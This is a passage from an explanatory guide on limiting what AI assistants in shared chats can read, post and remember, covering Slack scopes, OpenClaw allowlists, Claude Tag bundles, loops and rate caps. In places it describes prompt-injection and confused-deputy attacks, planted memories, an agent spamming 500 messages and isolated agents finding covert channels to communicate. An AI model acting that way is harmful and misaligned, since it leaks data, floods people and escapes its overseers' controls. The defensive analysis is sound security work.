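R is the set of documents a person may read. Without Chloe, the assistant could also use the project budget, and in a private chat with Ana it could use everything. Adding a reader can only shrink the set of documents the assistant can use or leave it unchanged.

If the check happens before the model receives the salary list, the software can withhold the list, and the model can't reveal anything from it. Once the model has read the list, the software has to catch every paraphrase and hint in the model's answer.

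The same check blocks the theft in Bhatt and colleagues' email example. Alice's assistant is writing to Bob, so it may use only what both of them can read. Bob's hidden instruction to reveal the confidential figure fails because the model doesn't have the figure. If Bob copies in Charlie, the software checks Charlie's permissions too. But the protection depends on knowing every recipient in advance, so it fails if the agent can later open a web address or choose someone else to write to.

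Kolhe, who works for the identity-software company Okta, blames four serious flaws from 2025 on the failure to check recipients' permissions, but that explanation doesn't fit one of them. At the software company ServiceNow, an attacker could impersonate any user whose email address they knew. Checking permissions wouldn't have helped, because the software was wrong about who the recipient was.

### What one guest costs

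In the example, Ana asks whether she can afford more testing, but the assistant can tell her only how long testing takes. She is entitled to a full answer but doesn't get one because Chloe is present. In a channel of forty employees, one outside contractor could limit the assistant to little more than public information. An operator can reduce this problem by having the assistant answer privately, but then the rest of the group can't benefit from the answer.

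Microsoft's *Copilot in Teams chats* describes a compromise in a preview version of Copilot, which answers with the permissions of whoever asked. If everyone in the chat can access the sources, or the answer comes from the web, the group sees it immediately. Otherwise, the person who asked gets a private preview and decides whether to share it. This solves the CFO's problem when the analyst asks, because Copilot would use the analyst's permissions. When the CFO asks, the protection depends on her noticing what the others shouldn't see, which she may miss if she is busy.

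Claude Tag assigns access by channel rather than by who is asking. Administrators can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member may see, which approximates what all members are allowed to see if the setting is kept up to date. By default, Anthropic disables Claude in any channel that includes a Slack guest, unless an administrator allows it. This prevents leaks to guests, but adding one guest can leave everyone in the channel without the assistant.

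### Memory and inference

Permissions on documents do not automatically cover the notes an assistant makes from them. If Ana discusses the salary list with the assistant in private, it might save a note that money is tight until June. Unless the software attaches permissions to the note, the assistant could repeat it to Chloe a week later without opening the list again.

*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes labelling each remembered item with the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant may use the item only if everyone who will see the answer is on that list. In symbols, the condition is V ⊆ Aud(F), where V is the set of current viewers and Aud(F) is the original audience of fact F. If the software can't tell who is present, it assumes that anyone might be and uses only public items.

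The rule also limits the damage from planted memories. If Chloe plants a false note in a chat with Ana and the assistant, the note can never reach a room that includes Ben, because Ben was not in that chat, but it can still mislead Ana.

In tests on 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the design, so the tests mainly show that the code implements the rule, not that it would withstand real attacks. The rule also withholds too much. If Ana and Ben each tell the assistant about the same office move in separate private chats, it can't mention the move when they are together, although both already know. Liu accepts this because working out what people already know would require the kind of guesswork that causes leaks.

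Summaries are harder to label because a summary of everything the assistant knows about a customer may combine facts from five rooms with different audiences. No one can tell afterwards which sentence came from which room. Liu's system withholds such summaries from everyone except the owner.

According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, Claude Tag shares what it learns in public channels across the whole workspace but keeps a separate memory for each private channel. If a private channel becomes public, new sessions no longer read the memory Claude saved while the channel was private. This prevents an obvious leak, but anyone in a channel can read its memory, so someone who joins a private channel can ask about notes from before they arrived.

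Even with a perfect permission check, people can infer restricted information from what they are allowed to see. Suppose Chloe may see the testing team's total monthly pay but not individual salaries. If one person joins in March and nothing else changes, she can subtract February's total from March's to get the new colleague's salary, even though the assistant used only permitted figures. A refusal can also reveal information. When someone rejects a Copilot preview, the whole chat receives a notice that a response could not be shared. For direct lookups, Liu's system gives the same "not found" reply whether an item is missing or off limits.

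The notes in the MuPPET tests are also hard to filter, because the private fact and the useful constraint often appear together. Suppose a note records that Ben can't travel in May because of medical treatment. If the software withholds the whole note, the assistant may book him on a flight that month. If it lets the note through, the model has to avoid revealing the reason. The software could store the constraint and the reason separately, but something, often another language model, has to split them correctly.

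## Permissions that limit where an assistant can read and post

Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. An assistant can't repeat a salary list it never received or pester people it can't contact. Chris Boyd's assistant needed to send one email a day to one person, but it could message every contact in his phone.

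An operator can apply the rule in the chat service, which limits what a credential can do. The operator can also apply it in the assistant's own software, which limits who can start a run, which tools the run can use and whose messages the model reads.

### What a Slack credential allows

A developer who builds a Slack app lists the permissions it needs, called scopes, and Slack ties the approved ones to the app's token. Slack checks the token on each request and returns an error if the required scope is missing, even if a hijacked model wrote a convincing request.

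Slack has separate permissions, called scopes, for reading and posting. Its *channels:history scope* lets an app view messages in public channels that someone has added it to, and groups:history does the same for private channels. An app can't post without chat:write. An app with only chat:write can announce finished builds in a channel but can't read the channel's history.

An app with chat:write can post only in public channels it has joined, unless it also has the chat:write.public scope. The chat:write.customize scope lets an app post under another name and picture, so that a message seems to come from a person in the conversation. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* calls this "a powerful ability" and requires the person's permission. An operator will rarely have a good reason to give an agent this scope.

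Even so, chat:write also lets an assistant that belongs to one channel write privately to people who have never been in it. If the app gives a person's user ID as the destination, Slack opens a direct message with that person. Slack generally allows an app one message per second in a channel and several hundred per minute across a workspace, a limit that protects its servers much better than it protects readers. At one message per second, the 500 messages that Boyd's assistant sent would take less than nine minutes to arrive in a single channel.

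Slack's advice is to sort scopes by risk. Kemple, in *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, suggests three groups:

- **Always allowed:** low-risk scopes such as chat:write.
- **Needing approval:** scopes that expose more sensitive data, such as channels:history and users:read, which gives access to the list of members.
- **Restricted:** high-risk scopes such as admin, which only the most trusted internal apps should have.

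Administrators can set Slack to automatically approve apps that request only low-risk scopes, and can run scripts that list the scopes of every installed app.

In Kemple's grouping, reading counts as more dangerous than posting. That makes sense for an app that posts notices its developer wrote, but an agent writes its own messages and may choose who gets them. For agents, chat:write belongs in the second group, because if an operator follows the list literally, an agent could get permission to message every employee without anyone reviewing the request.

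### Who can start a run

A personal WhatsApp account linked to OpenClaw has no permission scopes to choose from, so OpenClaw itself has to impose the limits. It treats direct messages and groups separately.

Direct messages use pairing by default. When a stranger writes to the assistant, the software replies with an eight-character code and doesn't process the message. The owner then approves or dismisses the request. OpenClaw's *Pairing* explains that a code expires after an hour and that each account holds at most three pending requests, after which the software ignores new ones. This limit prevents a spammer from sending the owner unlimited requests, but it also means three strangers can keep a fourth person waiting. The owner can also choose a fixed allowlist with no codes, open the assistant to everyone, or turn direct messages off.

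Approving an account doesn't confirm who is using it, so it's worth asking the person for the code by another route. If nobody yet has the right to give the assistant privileged commands, the first person approved from the command line gets that right, so owners should pair their own account first.

Approving a second person may also let them ask about what the owner said earlier. By default, all direct messages go into one continuing conversation, so that an owner can start on a laptop and carry on from a phone. A flatmate whom the owner approves joins the same conversation. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* recommends a separate conversation for each sender when several people can write to the assistant, but the owner has to change the setting.

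Groups go through a fixed series of checks:

1. The group policy either blocks all groups, admits only those on the allowlist, or admits every group. The default is the allowlist, and an empty list blocks everything.
2. The room has to be on the list.
3. The sender has to be on the list too. People whom the owner approved for direct messages don't get in automatically.
4. The mention rule then decides whether the message starts a run.

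Replying to one of the assistant's messages can count as a mention, but an unlisted sender who replies still fails the third check. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, every attack by an unapproved group member succeeded. A list of permitted senders should block such messages before they reach the model.

OpenClaw's developers advise owners to set a room's limits according to who is in it. They consider it normal to let anyone in a private family or team room start a run. Where strangers can join, they recommend accepting runs only from listed senders or only when a message mentions the assistant. Owners who leave a private room open need to notice new members, because a stranger added to the room could also start runs.

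An allowlist is also only as reliable as the identifiers on it. Telegram users can change their usernames, and someone else can later take an old one. GitLab records a flaw in which OpenClaw could match senders by Telegram username instead of by permanent numeric ID. OpenClaw now ignores usernames on these lists and logs a warning. Ash, the laboratory agent, had a similar weakness when it accepted a false owner because of his display name.

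### Which tools a run can use

Once a message has passed these checks, the owner can still limit what the assistant can do in response. OpenClaw lets an owner allow or deny tools for a whole room and make exceptions for particular senders. If the same rule both allows and denies a tool, the assistant cannot use it.

Suppose an owner adds the assistant to a family group on Telegram. The group's rule blocks the tools for running commands, reading files and writing files, but an exception for the owner's numeric ID allows running commands. If a cousin asks the assistant to run a command, the software blocks it because she has no exception. If the owner asks, the software applies the exception because it is more specific than the group's rule.

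These rules apply on top of the agent's general tool policy. If the owner has denied commands everywhere, the exception in the family group has no effect. This protects owners who forget an old rule for one room, since that rule can't allow something they have since blocked for the whole agent.

OpenClaw also offers a preset that gives the assistant full access to the computer in the owner's direct messages but runs group conversations in a sandbox without access to files, commands or scheduled jobs. The assistant still has its messaging tools in group conversations. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that an agent with the message tool can by default send messages to other conversations, including on other chat services. A member who manipulated the assistant in a WhatsApp group might therefore get it to write to someone on Signal.

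Sender lists don't prevent this, because they only control who can write to the assistant. An owner who wants to limit whom the assistant can write to has to restrict sending separately. A simpler option is to deny the message tool. OpenClaw then posts the model's final text in the conversation where the request came from, which is enough for many assistants.

### Whose words the model reads

An allowlist doesn't filter the earlier or quoted messages that the model reads. A separate setting, contextVisibility, controls those and has three modes. The default passes on everything, the strictest passes on only messages from allowed senders, and the third also passes on a message that the sender explicitly quotes or replies to.

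Suppose an uncle in the family group who isn't on the allowlist writes that Sunday's dinner is now at six, and a cousin who is on it asks the assistant when dinner starts. Under the default, the model reads the uncle's message and can answer correctly. The strictest mode keeps the message from the model, which may then give the old time, but it would also block any hidden instruction in the message, such as one to send the uncle the family's address list. Under the third mode, the model would see the uncle's message only if the cousin replied to it. This is a reasonable compromise for a family, but an attacker can still get a message to the model by getting an allowed member to quote it.

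The developers treat complaints about the default as suggestions for tightening the system, not as reports of a broken security check. This is reasonable because the default does what the documentation describes, though it may surprise an owner who has listed trusted people. The setting also filters only chat messages that the software supplies, not web pages or emails that the agent opens with a tool.

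When a company restricts access to Claude Tag by role, an excluded employee can't start a task, but their replies in a colleague's thread still reach Claude with a label. Anthropic says Claude can read these replies as background and doesn't act on them. This keeps the conversation intact, but it relies more on the model than deleting the replies would.

### Borrowing an account or having one

An assistant that uses its owner's account can reach everything the owner can until the operator removes access, while an assistant with its own account starts with no access and the operator adds what it needs. A separate account makes it easier to follow least privilege because a forgotten step usually leaves the assistant with too little access, which people notice quickly.

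A separate account also makes the assistant easier to remove. If an agent uses its owner's personal WhatsApp account, the owner has to disconnect it without disrupting the rest of the account, and may struggle to tell which old messages the agent sent. Anthropic argues that when Claude has its own identity, a company can revoke that identity to end Claude's access everywhere the identity was used. Logs in other systems also show Claude's actions under its own name.

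In Claude Tag, an administrator groups credentials, code repositories and other resources into a bundle, which can apply to all of Slack, one workspace or one channel. A channel inherits the bundles that apply to its workspace and to all of Slack, so administrators should put very little in the company-wide bundle. Removing a bundle from a channel doesn't remove what the channel inherits.

If two bundles have credentials for the same service, Claude uses the credentials from the bundle attached to the narrower scope. If the service refuses those, Claude doesn't try the other bundle's. For example, if the workspace has a key that can change records in a database, an administrator can attach a read-only key to the general channel so that Claude can only read records from there.

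Administrators can also write standing instructions for each channel, but Anthropic calls these "guidance, not an enforced guardrail" and recommends access controls to block actions.

Installing Claude Tag doesn't put Claude in any channel. Anthropic's *What the Claude Slack app can access* explains that a member has to invite it or ask it to join a public channel. Administrators can now also have it join new public channels whose names match a pattern, such as names starting with "inc-" for incidents. They can block patterns too, and a block takes priority. Because the rules depend on channel names, anyone who can rename a channel may change what Claude can access there, probably without realising it.

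In July 2026 Anthropic excluded Claude from every channel shared with another company, whatever the settings. It now treats these channels like channels with guests, where Claude stays off until an administrator allows it. The intermediate setting, "Channel only", removes everything the channel inherits from the workspace and leaves what an administrator attached to the channel itself. If a guest joins during a conversation, the next message from an employee restarts the conversation with the reduced access. Guests can talk to Claude but can't approve its requests to use tools. They can also ask Claude to repeat or change the channel's notes, so someone should read those notes before inviting a client.

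### The case against shared credentials

The main objection to Claude's separate identity is that everyone in a channel can use it. Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, gives the example of a product manager who gets Claude to undo a software release, which the manager isn't allowed to do directly. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its greater access on behalf of someone who has less. Borah also points out that people join Slack channels for convenience, and few companies keep track of who can use an agent's access as membership changes.

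Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in the problem. But Anthropic describes the same behaviour in its own documentation. It warns that anyone who joins a public channel gets the access of any bundle attached to it, and advises keeping powerful credentials in private channels.

The security company Tenable reported its concerns about the access model to Anthropic on 30 June 2026, a week after the launch. Anthropic replied the same day, explaining how the model worked, and later passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) compares the arrangement to the bots companies already use to release software, which also have one credential for everyone. The comparison is fair up to a point, but people can do much more with Claude's shared credential because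 Claude accepts almost any request they can put into words, while a release bot does only the few things its developers chose.

Tenable also says that limiting Claude to the channel's access helps security because people can't bring their own privileges into the channel through Claude. In the OpenID Foundation's example, the chief financial officer exposed salaries because the assistant had her access. An assistant with only the channel's access couldn't have opened the files unless an administrator had granted the channel access to them.

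That protection depends on how the administrator connects each service. According to Tenable, connections to services such as Google Drive reuse the login of the administrator who set them up. If that login is personal, the channel may get access to that person's files. Anthropic's model assumes a service account, which belongs to the assistant rather than an employee, so the administrator should create one before connecting any service.

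Anthropic also considers it an advantage that a company's other systems log Claude's work under Claude's account. Borah objects that these logs don't show who asked for the work. Anthropic's own log does, so an investigator can match the two to find out, but a company may not have time to do this during an incident.

Anthropic has announced a further check that would let Claude act only if both the channel and the person asking have permission. This would stop the product manager, but it wouldn't by itself stop Claude from showing an authorised person's answer to everyone else in the channel. To prevent that, the software would have to compare the permissions of all the readers. In August Borah advised companies to plan as though the check didn't exist. Anthropic still lists as a benefit that Claude's abilities in a channel don't depend on who asks.

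Claude can now use an employee's own connected accounts for a task in a channel if the employee agrees. The permission covers only that employee's requests, and Claude sometimes holds the result for review before posting it. Using the employee's accounts is convenient, but it brings back some of the risk that giving Claude a separate identity was meant to remove.

The shared identity seems the better choice when everyone in a channel has roughly the same access, but it is hard to justify in a large public channel with access to something sensitive. Claude Tag has no per-channel list of permitted users, so a company that wants only five people to use a tool needs a private channel with only those five members.

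### An assistant that reads two rooms and posts in one

Suppose Ana, who runs the small software company from the earlier example, wants a daily summary of customer complaints. Her staff copy complaints into a public Slack channel called #customers, and the engineers work in another called #bugs. The assistant should read both, post only in #bugs and email nobody.

She creates a Slack app with its own token and gives it the channels:history and chat:write scopes. She leaves out the scopes for private channels, for channels the app hasn't joined and for posting under another name. Then she adds the app to the two rooms.

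The app can still post in #customers, because chat:write applies to every channel it belongs to, and it can send direct messages to her staff. Slack has no scope that limits posting to #bugs. She could make #customers read-only, but her staff need to write there.

The solution is to keep the token away from the model. Ana's software holds the token and gives the model a tool that accepts only message text. The software fills in the ID of #bugs itself, so the model can't choose another destination.

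| Action | Slack's scopes alone | With a tool fixed to #bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Read #customers and #bugs | Yes | Yes |
| Post in #bugs | Yes | Yes |
| Post in #customers | Yes | No |
| Send a direct message to an employee | Yes | No |
| Read a private channel | No | No |
| Post in a channel the app hasn't joined | No | No |

To keep the agent from sending email, Ana links no mail account and removes the browser and the ability to run commands. With either tool, the agent might find a webmail page or a contact form, as Claude Haiku did on the Philadelphia police site. She also has her software turn off Slack's link previews, which could leak customer data.

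Ana should then test the limits by asking the assistant to post in #customers and to message Ben, one of her engineers. She needs to confirm that the software gives it no way to do either. A refusal from the model proves little, because the model might agree another time.

A mistaken or hijacked run could still do a fair amount of damage in #bugs:

- It could post a customer's private details in front of engineers who have no reason to see them.
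- It could invent a serious fault and send the team looking for it, or leave out a real one.
- It could post a link to a malicious site. Without a preview nothing happens automatically, but an engineer who trusts the daily summary may click on it.
- It could post hundreds of messages, since Ana has limited the destination and not the number.

The complaints come from outside the company, so an attacker can get text to the model by submitting one. Ana has accepted that risk because the assistant is useless without the complaints, but she has made sure that its worst messages go to a dozen colleagues who can ask her about them, and not to her customers.

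### What narrow permissions cost

Ana had to write her own tool because Slack's scopes were too coarse for an ordinary request. Many operators will instead grant the nearest scope that works and rely on an instruction to the model for any limits the scope doesn't enforce.

Removing permissions also removes features. Atlassian's *Slack apps scopes reference* lists the features companies may lose if they cut back the Slack permissions of Jira, its work-tracking program. Without channels:history, for example, Jira can't use the participants in a thread to suggest who should take on a task. Anthropic lets administrators restrict Claude's keyword search to the channels it has joined, but says that most organisations can leave the search open, because Claude may otherwise miss context that a team expects it to have. Vendors have an interest in broad access, but narrower access does limit what an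 assistant can do. Steph Soderborg's survey of customer problems at Anthropic, for example, depended on reading many channels.

Permissions also need maintenance because channels get renamed, contractors leave, and the people who set up bundles change jobs. Tenable recommends reviewing each channel's membership together with Claude's access there, and checking who can add members on the same schedule as the company's other access reviews. This is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of channels. Even after an administrator deletes a bundle, sessions already running may keep its credentials for a short time.

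An operator may also overlook a communication route that no permission covers. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had found ways to communicate with one another.

Even perfect permissions don't control when or how often an assistant posts. Ana's assistant may post in #bugs, so it could post there at three in the morning, or forty times in an afternoon about the same typo. Slack checks whether the app has the right to post and whether it is posting too fast for the servers, and these posts would pass both checks.

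## What makes an assistant speak: mentions, timers, loops and caps

When and how often an assistant posts depends mostly on what starts a run and what the software does with the model's text. An operator can control both with fixed rules, such as letting the assistant answer only when someone mentions it or capping how many messages it sends an hour. Such rules are predictable, but they apply just as strictly in situations the operator didn't anticipate.

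### Waiting for a mention

Mention gating, the last of OpenClaw's checks on a group message, is a simple rule that filters out many messages, because most messages in a group aren't meant for the assistant. If a family chat has 200 messages a day and three of them mention the assistant, the model runs three times.

Services such as Slack and Discord mark a message when it mentions a particular account, and OpenClaw can use that marker to recognise a mention. It can also search the text for patterns the owner has chosen, such as "openclaw", or for the agent's own name if the owner has chosen none. Searching the text causes more mistakes. For example, an assistant named Max may answer whenever the family discusses a nephew called Max, so owners can switch the patterns off in particular rooms. OpenClaw enforces mention gating only where it can detect mentions.

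By default, the gateway stores up to 50 messages that don't mention the assistant as background for the next run. According to OpenClaw's *Messages*, one heading labels these messages as context and another marks the message the model should answer. If a cousin asks the assistant which of the suggested dates is free, the model can see the dates. In a busy group, the start of the discussion may no longer be stored.

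People often split one request across several messages, and a reply to each one would be tiresome. OpenClaw can wait briefly and combine text messages from the same sender into one run. Its sample settings use a five-second wait for WhatsApp.

Mention gating also keeps the assistant silent when it could have helped. Someone may ask a question in #bugs that the assistant answered the day before, but get no reply because they didn't tag the assistant. In Claude Tag, an edit never starts a run, so the person has to send a new message with the mention rather than add it to the old one.

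### Speech as a tool call

Some owners want an assistant to follow the whole conversation and join in when it has something useful to add. If they just turn mention gating off, every admitted message starts a run, and because the model always produces text, it needs a way to decline. In OpenClaw's older method, the software posted nothing if the model replied with only a set code word.

This method's weakness is that any other wording gets posted to the room. *How to Stop OpenClaw Cron Agents from Sending Messages*, an unsigned web guide, describes an hourly job with instructions to "stop silently" if a folder was empty. The agent posted on Discord that the folder was empty and that it was stopping silently. This is only an anecdote, but the mistake is plausible.

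OpenClaw's mode for ambient room events avoids this problem because the model can post only by calling the message tool. If the model writes that it has nothing to say, that text goes to a log instead of the room.

This works well for conversation not addressed to the assistant. It is riskier for direct questions, because if the model writes a good answer but fails to call the tool, the person who asked is left waiting. OpenClaw therefore posts answers to ordinary group requests automatically unless the owner chooses otherwise, and recommends the stricter mode only with models that use tools reliably. In one-to-one chats, its default is to replace a bare code word with a short visible reply, presumably because the other person expects one.

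Two mistakes in the settings can make an ambient assistant useless. If the owner leaves mention gating on, messages that don't mention the assistant never reach the model as room events. If the agent lacks the message tool, which OpenClaw's preset for coding agents leaves out, OpenClaw warns that it "will listen to room events and can never speak". People in the room can't tell such an agent from one that is choosing to stay quiet. An owner who wants an assistant that only reads could leave the tool out on purpose.

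In the family chat above, the ambient mode would run the model up to 200 times a day instead of three, even if the agent never posted. When the agent is busy and its queue fills up, OpenClaw discards room events before it discards requests.

### Claude Tag's rules for untagged messages

Claude Tag leaves more of the decision to the model, but limits what the model may do. Anthropic says that under the default setting, "Respond automatically", Claude reads the messages in a channel and usually does nothing. It may post a reply if it already has the answer and can fit it in one message. It may also pass a new detail to a task it is working on elsewhere, without posting in the channel. It starts longer work from an untagged message only if someone in the channel has told it to take on that kind of work.

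Claude may also offer to do something, either in a one-line reply or in a private suggestion, a card only one person can see. If that person accepts, Claude starts work in the thread and a public message quotes the suggestion. If they decline, the card disappears and Claude posts nothing. An unanswered suggestion expires after a day. Private suggestions are a good way to make uncertain offers because a bad guess interrupts one person rather than the whole channel.

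People who find Claude too talkative can quiet it themselves:

| What to quiet | How | What still gets a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted replies in one thread | Tell Claude there to respond only when mentioned | Mentions in the thread |
| A whole thread | Type !mute, or click thumbs-down on a reply | A mention with a request, which ends the mute |
| A whole channel | Choose "Only when @-mentioned" | People's mentions, and threads Claude had already joined |
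| Private suggestions to oneself | Mute them for a week | Everything else |
| Everything in a channel | Remove Claude from it | Nothing |

Even a mute like Claude's might not have ended the laboratory agent Ash's long argument, since anyone can lift it with a new request.

Any member of a channel can set Claude to respond there only when mentioned, unless an administrator has locked the setting. This gives control to the people who receive the messages, but it also lets one irritated member turn off replies that others find useful. There is no company-wide setting, so an administrator who wants Claude to wait for mentions in 300 channels has to change each one.

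Claude also records whether people act on its unprompted replies, and it replies less in channels where people ignore them. This should help, but the measure is imperfect because someone may read a useful answer and have no reason to respond.

Claude stops reading a channel's general conversation when there have been a high number of messages since it last posted, or when it has neither posted nor been mentioned for more than ten days. Channels attached to on-call duty are exempt. Claude posts no notice when it stops reading, and it starts again when someone mentions it. The rule probably saves customers money, since Anthropic's cost reports include the cost of reading watched channels.

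### Scheduled checks

A timer can start a run when nobody has written anything. A new OpenClaw installation sets up one timed job, the "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes and reports to the owner by direct message. It replaces the heartbeat, an older half-hourly check that OpenClaw had retired by November 2026. When an upgrade converts an old heartbeat, the new job has its own instructions, schedule and history, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

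Owners can now see and edit these checks more easily, but ordinary jobs don't suppress duplicate alerts the way the heartbeat did. The assistant may report the same unpaid bill at nine, half past nine and ten. The upgrade prints a note about this only once, so an owner could easily miss it.

One remedy is to have the agent record what it has already reported. OpenClaw gives each job a private notepad that the model reads on the next run, though the model still has to use it properly. A script is more dependable for simple checks, such as whether a bank balance has changed, but it can't judge whether an email is important. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes scripts that keep data between runs and send a message only when the code explicitly triggers one.

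The two methods also work together. In an example from Nous Research, which makes the Hermes assistant, a script checks a web page for changes every hour. If the page has changed, the model summarises the difference. Otherwise, the model replies with a marker for silence and the software sends nothing.

#### How a small error rate adds up

A check every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day. Suppose that nothing needs the owner's attention, but the model wrongly decides that something does in 5% of checks. The expected number of needless messages is

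48 × 0.05 = 2.4 a day.

The 5% is only an illustration, but few people would call a model careless if it was right 95% of the time. If the errors were independent, only about 9% of days would pass without a false alarm (0.95⁴⁸). The total number of false alarms also grows with each job the owner adds.

| Number of jobs | Every 30 minutes, all day | Every 30 minutes, 08:00–22:00 | Every 2 hours, all day |
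|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 24 | 14 | 6 |

A job that runs every half hour makes 336 checks a week, so to send only one needless message a week, the model can make a mistake in only one of them, or about 0.3%. Running the check less often is much easier than reaching that error rate. In practice, errors also tend to repeat, because a model that misreads an email at 9:00 may misread it again at 9:30. Without duplicate suppression, the owner gets a message both times.

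An operator can often use an event instead of a timer to start the assistant. OpenClaw can start a job when a line containing "ERROR" appears in a log. Claude Tag can follow a proposed code change and post when the tests finish. If no such event occurs, the model doesn't run, so it can't raise a false alarm.

#### Quiet hours and the right recipient

OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes a setting called active hours, which limits a job to part of the day. If the window runs from 08:00 to 22:00, the software skips every recurring check outside it. A one-time reminder due at 23:00 waits until the morning. The setting doesn't stop the assistant from answering a message that arrives at midnight. If the owner sets the same start and end time, the window is empty and the job never runs.

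Time zones can also cause scheduled messages to arrive at the wrong hour. Claude Tag's schedules default to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and Anthropic's *Set up routines* warns that Claude may guess the time zone if a request doesn't name one. In winter, a summary scheduled for 9 a.m. UTC reaches someone in California at 1 a.m.

Another OpenClaw setting makes a job wait until the agent has no other work. On a busy shared agent, that moment may never come.

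The operator also has to decide who gets a job's result. OpenClaw can send it to the most recently used conversation, which is convenient but could reveal a medical appointment to a family group if the owner last used that chat. The safer setting sends the result only to a direct chat with an owner the software has positively identified. If OpenClaw can't find such a chat, it still runs the job but doesn't send the result elsewhere.

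OpenClaw's *Automation delivery* notes that this setting covers only the final reply, so an agent with the message tool may still send messages during the run even when the owner has turned delivery off. An owner who wants a job to report to nobody else also has to limit its tools.

In Claude Tag, scheduled jobs belong to a channel, and anyone there can list, edit or disable them, so a team can turn off an unwanted weekly summary without finding the person who created it. A job keeps running if its creator leaves the company, but stops if someone removes its creator from the channel.

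### How two automatic responders keep each other going

Email server operators dealt with endless automatic conversations long before language models. If Ana and Ben are both on holiday, and each has a program that answers every email with an away message, one email between them can start the programs replying to each other indefinitely.

1. Before leaving, Ana sends Ben a question.
2. Ben's program replies that he is away.
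3. Ana's program receives that reply as new mail and answers that she is away.
4. Ben's program receives Ana's note as new mail and answers again.

Each program does what its owner wanted, and neither is set up to stop, so the exchange continues until a mailbox fills up or one of the owners comes home and stops it.

In a group, the number of messages can also grow. Suppose three assistants answer every message that they didn't write. A person says hello and gets three replies. Each reply draws answers from the other two assistants, so the next rounds have six messages, then twelve, then twenty-four, and the tenth would have 1,536. These loops are harder to spot than loops of holiday notes, because language models word each reply differently and may add a question. A filter for identical messages would miss them.

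#### The remedy for email

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a proposed internet standard also known as RFC 3834, sets out rules for such programs. Automatic replies should carry a hidden label, the Auto-Submitted field, and programs should not answer messages labeled as automatic. In the example, Ben's program labels its first reply, and Ana's program detects the label and does not respond.

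The label works only if the sender adds it and the recipient checks it, so Moore also recommends that a holiday program send the same person the same notice at most once in seven days. Ana's program can then stop the loop even if Ben's follows none of the rules. Leaving the return address empty in the message's delivery instructions is another precaution, because error reports and other automatic replies then have no address to go to.

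An assistant that answers real questions can't limit itself to one reply a week, but its operator can still use the label. Moore's definition covers any direct reply by an automatic process, which presumably includes one written by a language model. But if Ana's and Ben's assistants both follow the rule while trying to arrange a meeting, neither answers the other. An operator who wants them to negotiate has to make an exception and limit the number of replies in some other way.

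#### The remedy for chat

The simplest protection in a chat room is for the assistant to ignore other bots, or to answer them only when they mention it. In Claude Tag, Claude reads alerts from other apps as background but replies only if the alert contains @Claude. If an administrator or member has made the channel mention-only, Claude doesn't reply to a bot's new post even when it contains @Claude, but it still replies when a person mentions it.

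By default, OpenClaw ignores messages from other OpenClaw accounts on Matrix, an open chat network. The owner can allow these messages, with or without requiring a mention. On Slack and Discord, OpenClaw accepts messages from bots under the usual rules for mentions and senders.

A mention rule doesn't stop a loop between two bots that address each other by name in every reply. According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, the software also limits a pair of bots to 20 messages in any 60 seconds. If they exceed that, it stops responding to that pair's messages for a minute.

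That guard stops rapid exchanges but not slow ones. Two bots that stayed exactly at the limit could exchange 28,800 messages a day. The laboratory conversation between Ash and Flux averaged fewer than five tokens a minute, so the guard would almost certainly have let it continue. A limit on the number of turns works better for slow conversations. When several agents in one OpenClaw installation discuss the same incoming message, the software allows at most four rounds and 32 turns, however slowly they answer.

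The guard also depends on knowing which accounts are bots. If two cousins connect assistants to their personal WhatsApp accounts, each assistant's messages come from a human's number. Mention gating may protect their family group, but in a direct chat between the cousins, each assistant may fail to detect that the other is a bot.

An agent can also create a loop on its own by scheduling more and more work for itself. Nous Research prevents this in Hermes by disabling the scheduling tools during scheduled runs, so one job can't create another.

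### A cap on messages

A rate limit caps how many messages an assistant can send, whatever the reason for sending them. None of the rules above does this, so an assistant can obey every mention rule and still send hundreds of messages in answer to a single request.

A common form of cap is the token bucket, which holds up to a fixed number of tokens. (These are unrelated to the tokens in which models read text.) Each token permits one message and is used up when that message is sent. The software adds new tokens at a steady pace until the bucket is full, and refuses to send when the bucket is empty.

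Suppose the bucket holds five tokens and gains one every ten minutes. An agent that goes out of control can send five messages immediately, then one after ten minutes, one after twenty, and so on. By the end of the first hour, it has sent at most

5 + 60/10 = 11 messages.

After sending a few messages together, the assistant can send six an hour. At this rate, the 500 messages that Chris Boyd's assistant sent would have taken almost three and a half days, giving him plenty of time to turn it off. In normal use, the owner would hardly notice the limit, because the assistant could still send a few messages together when needed.

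A limit of eleven messages per clock hour is easier to explain but looser, because an agent could send eleven at 8:59 and another eleven at 9:00. With the token bucket, it could send no more than six in those two minutes.

The details matter as much as the numbers:

- **What the limit counts.** If each recipient has a separate bucket, an assistant with 100 contacts can send 500 messages at once. An operator who wants to protect the contacts needs a limit on the total too.
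- **How long it lasts.** The bucket above still allows 149 messages in the first 24 hours. A second, daily limit of perhaps 20 would make more sense for a personal assistant.
- **What happens to a refused message.** The software can discard it, hold it until a token arrives, or return an error to the model. A held message may be out of date when it arrives. A model that gets an error may try another channel, so the limit should cover all of them.

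The limit also has to be enforced by the software that sends the messages. A model told to send no more than eleven an hour has to count its own messages, and it may have no record of what it sent in an earlier run.

### Digests and spending limits

A digest collects everything that can wait into one message at a fixed time, so twenty updates during the day cause only one interruption. Anthropic suggests asking Claude Tag to watch several channels and post once a day, skipping days with nothing relevant. For recurring posts, Anthropic recommends specifying a format with one line per item and leaving out items that are fine and haven't changed. Otherwise, the digest may be too long to save anyone time.

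If news arrives at random times, a daily digest delays items by an average of twelve hours, and sometimes by almost twenty-four. This delay is acceptable for a list of minor bugs but not for a server failure.

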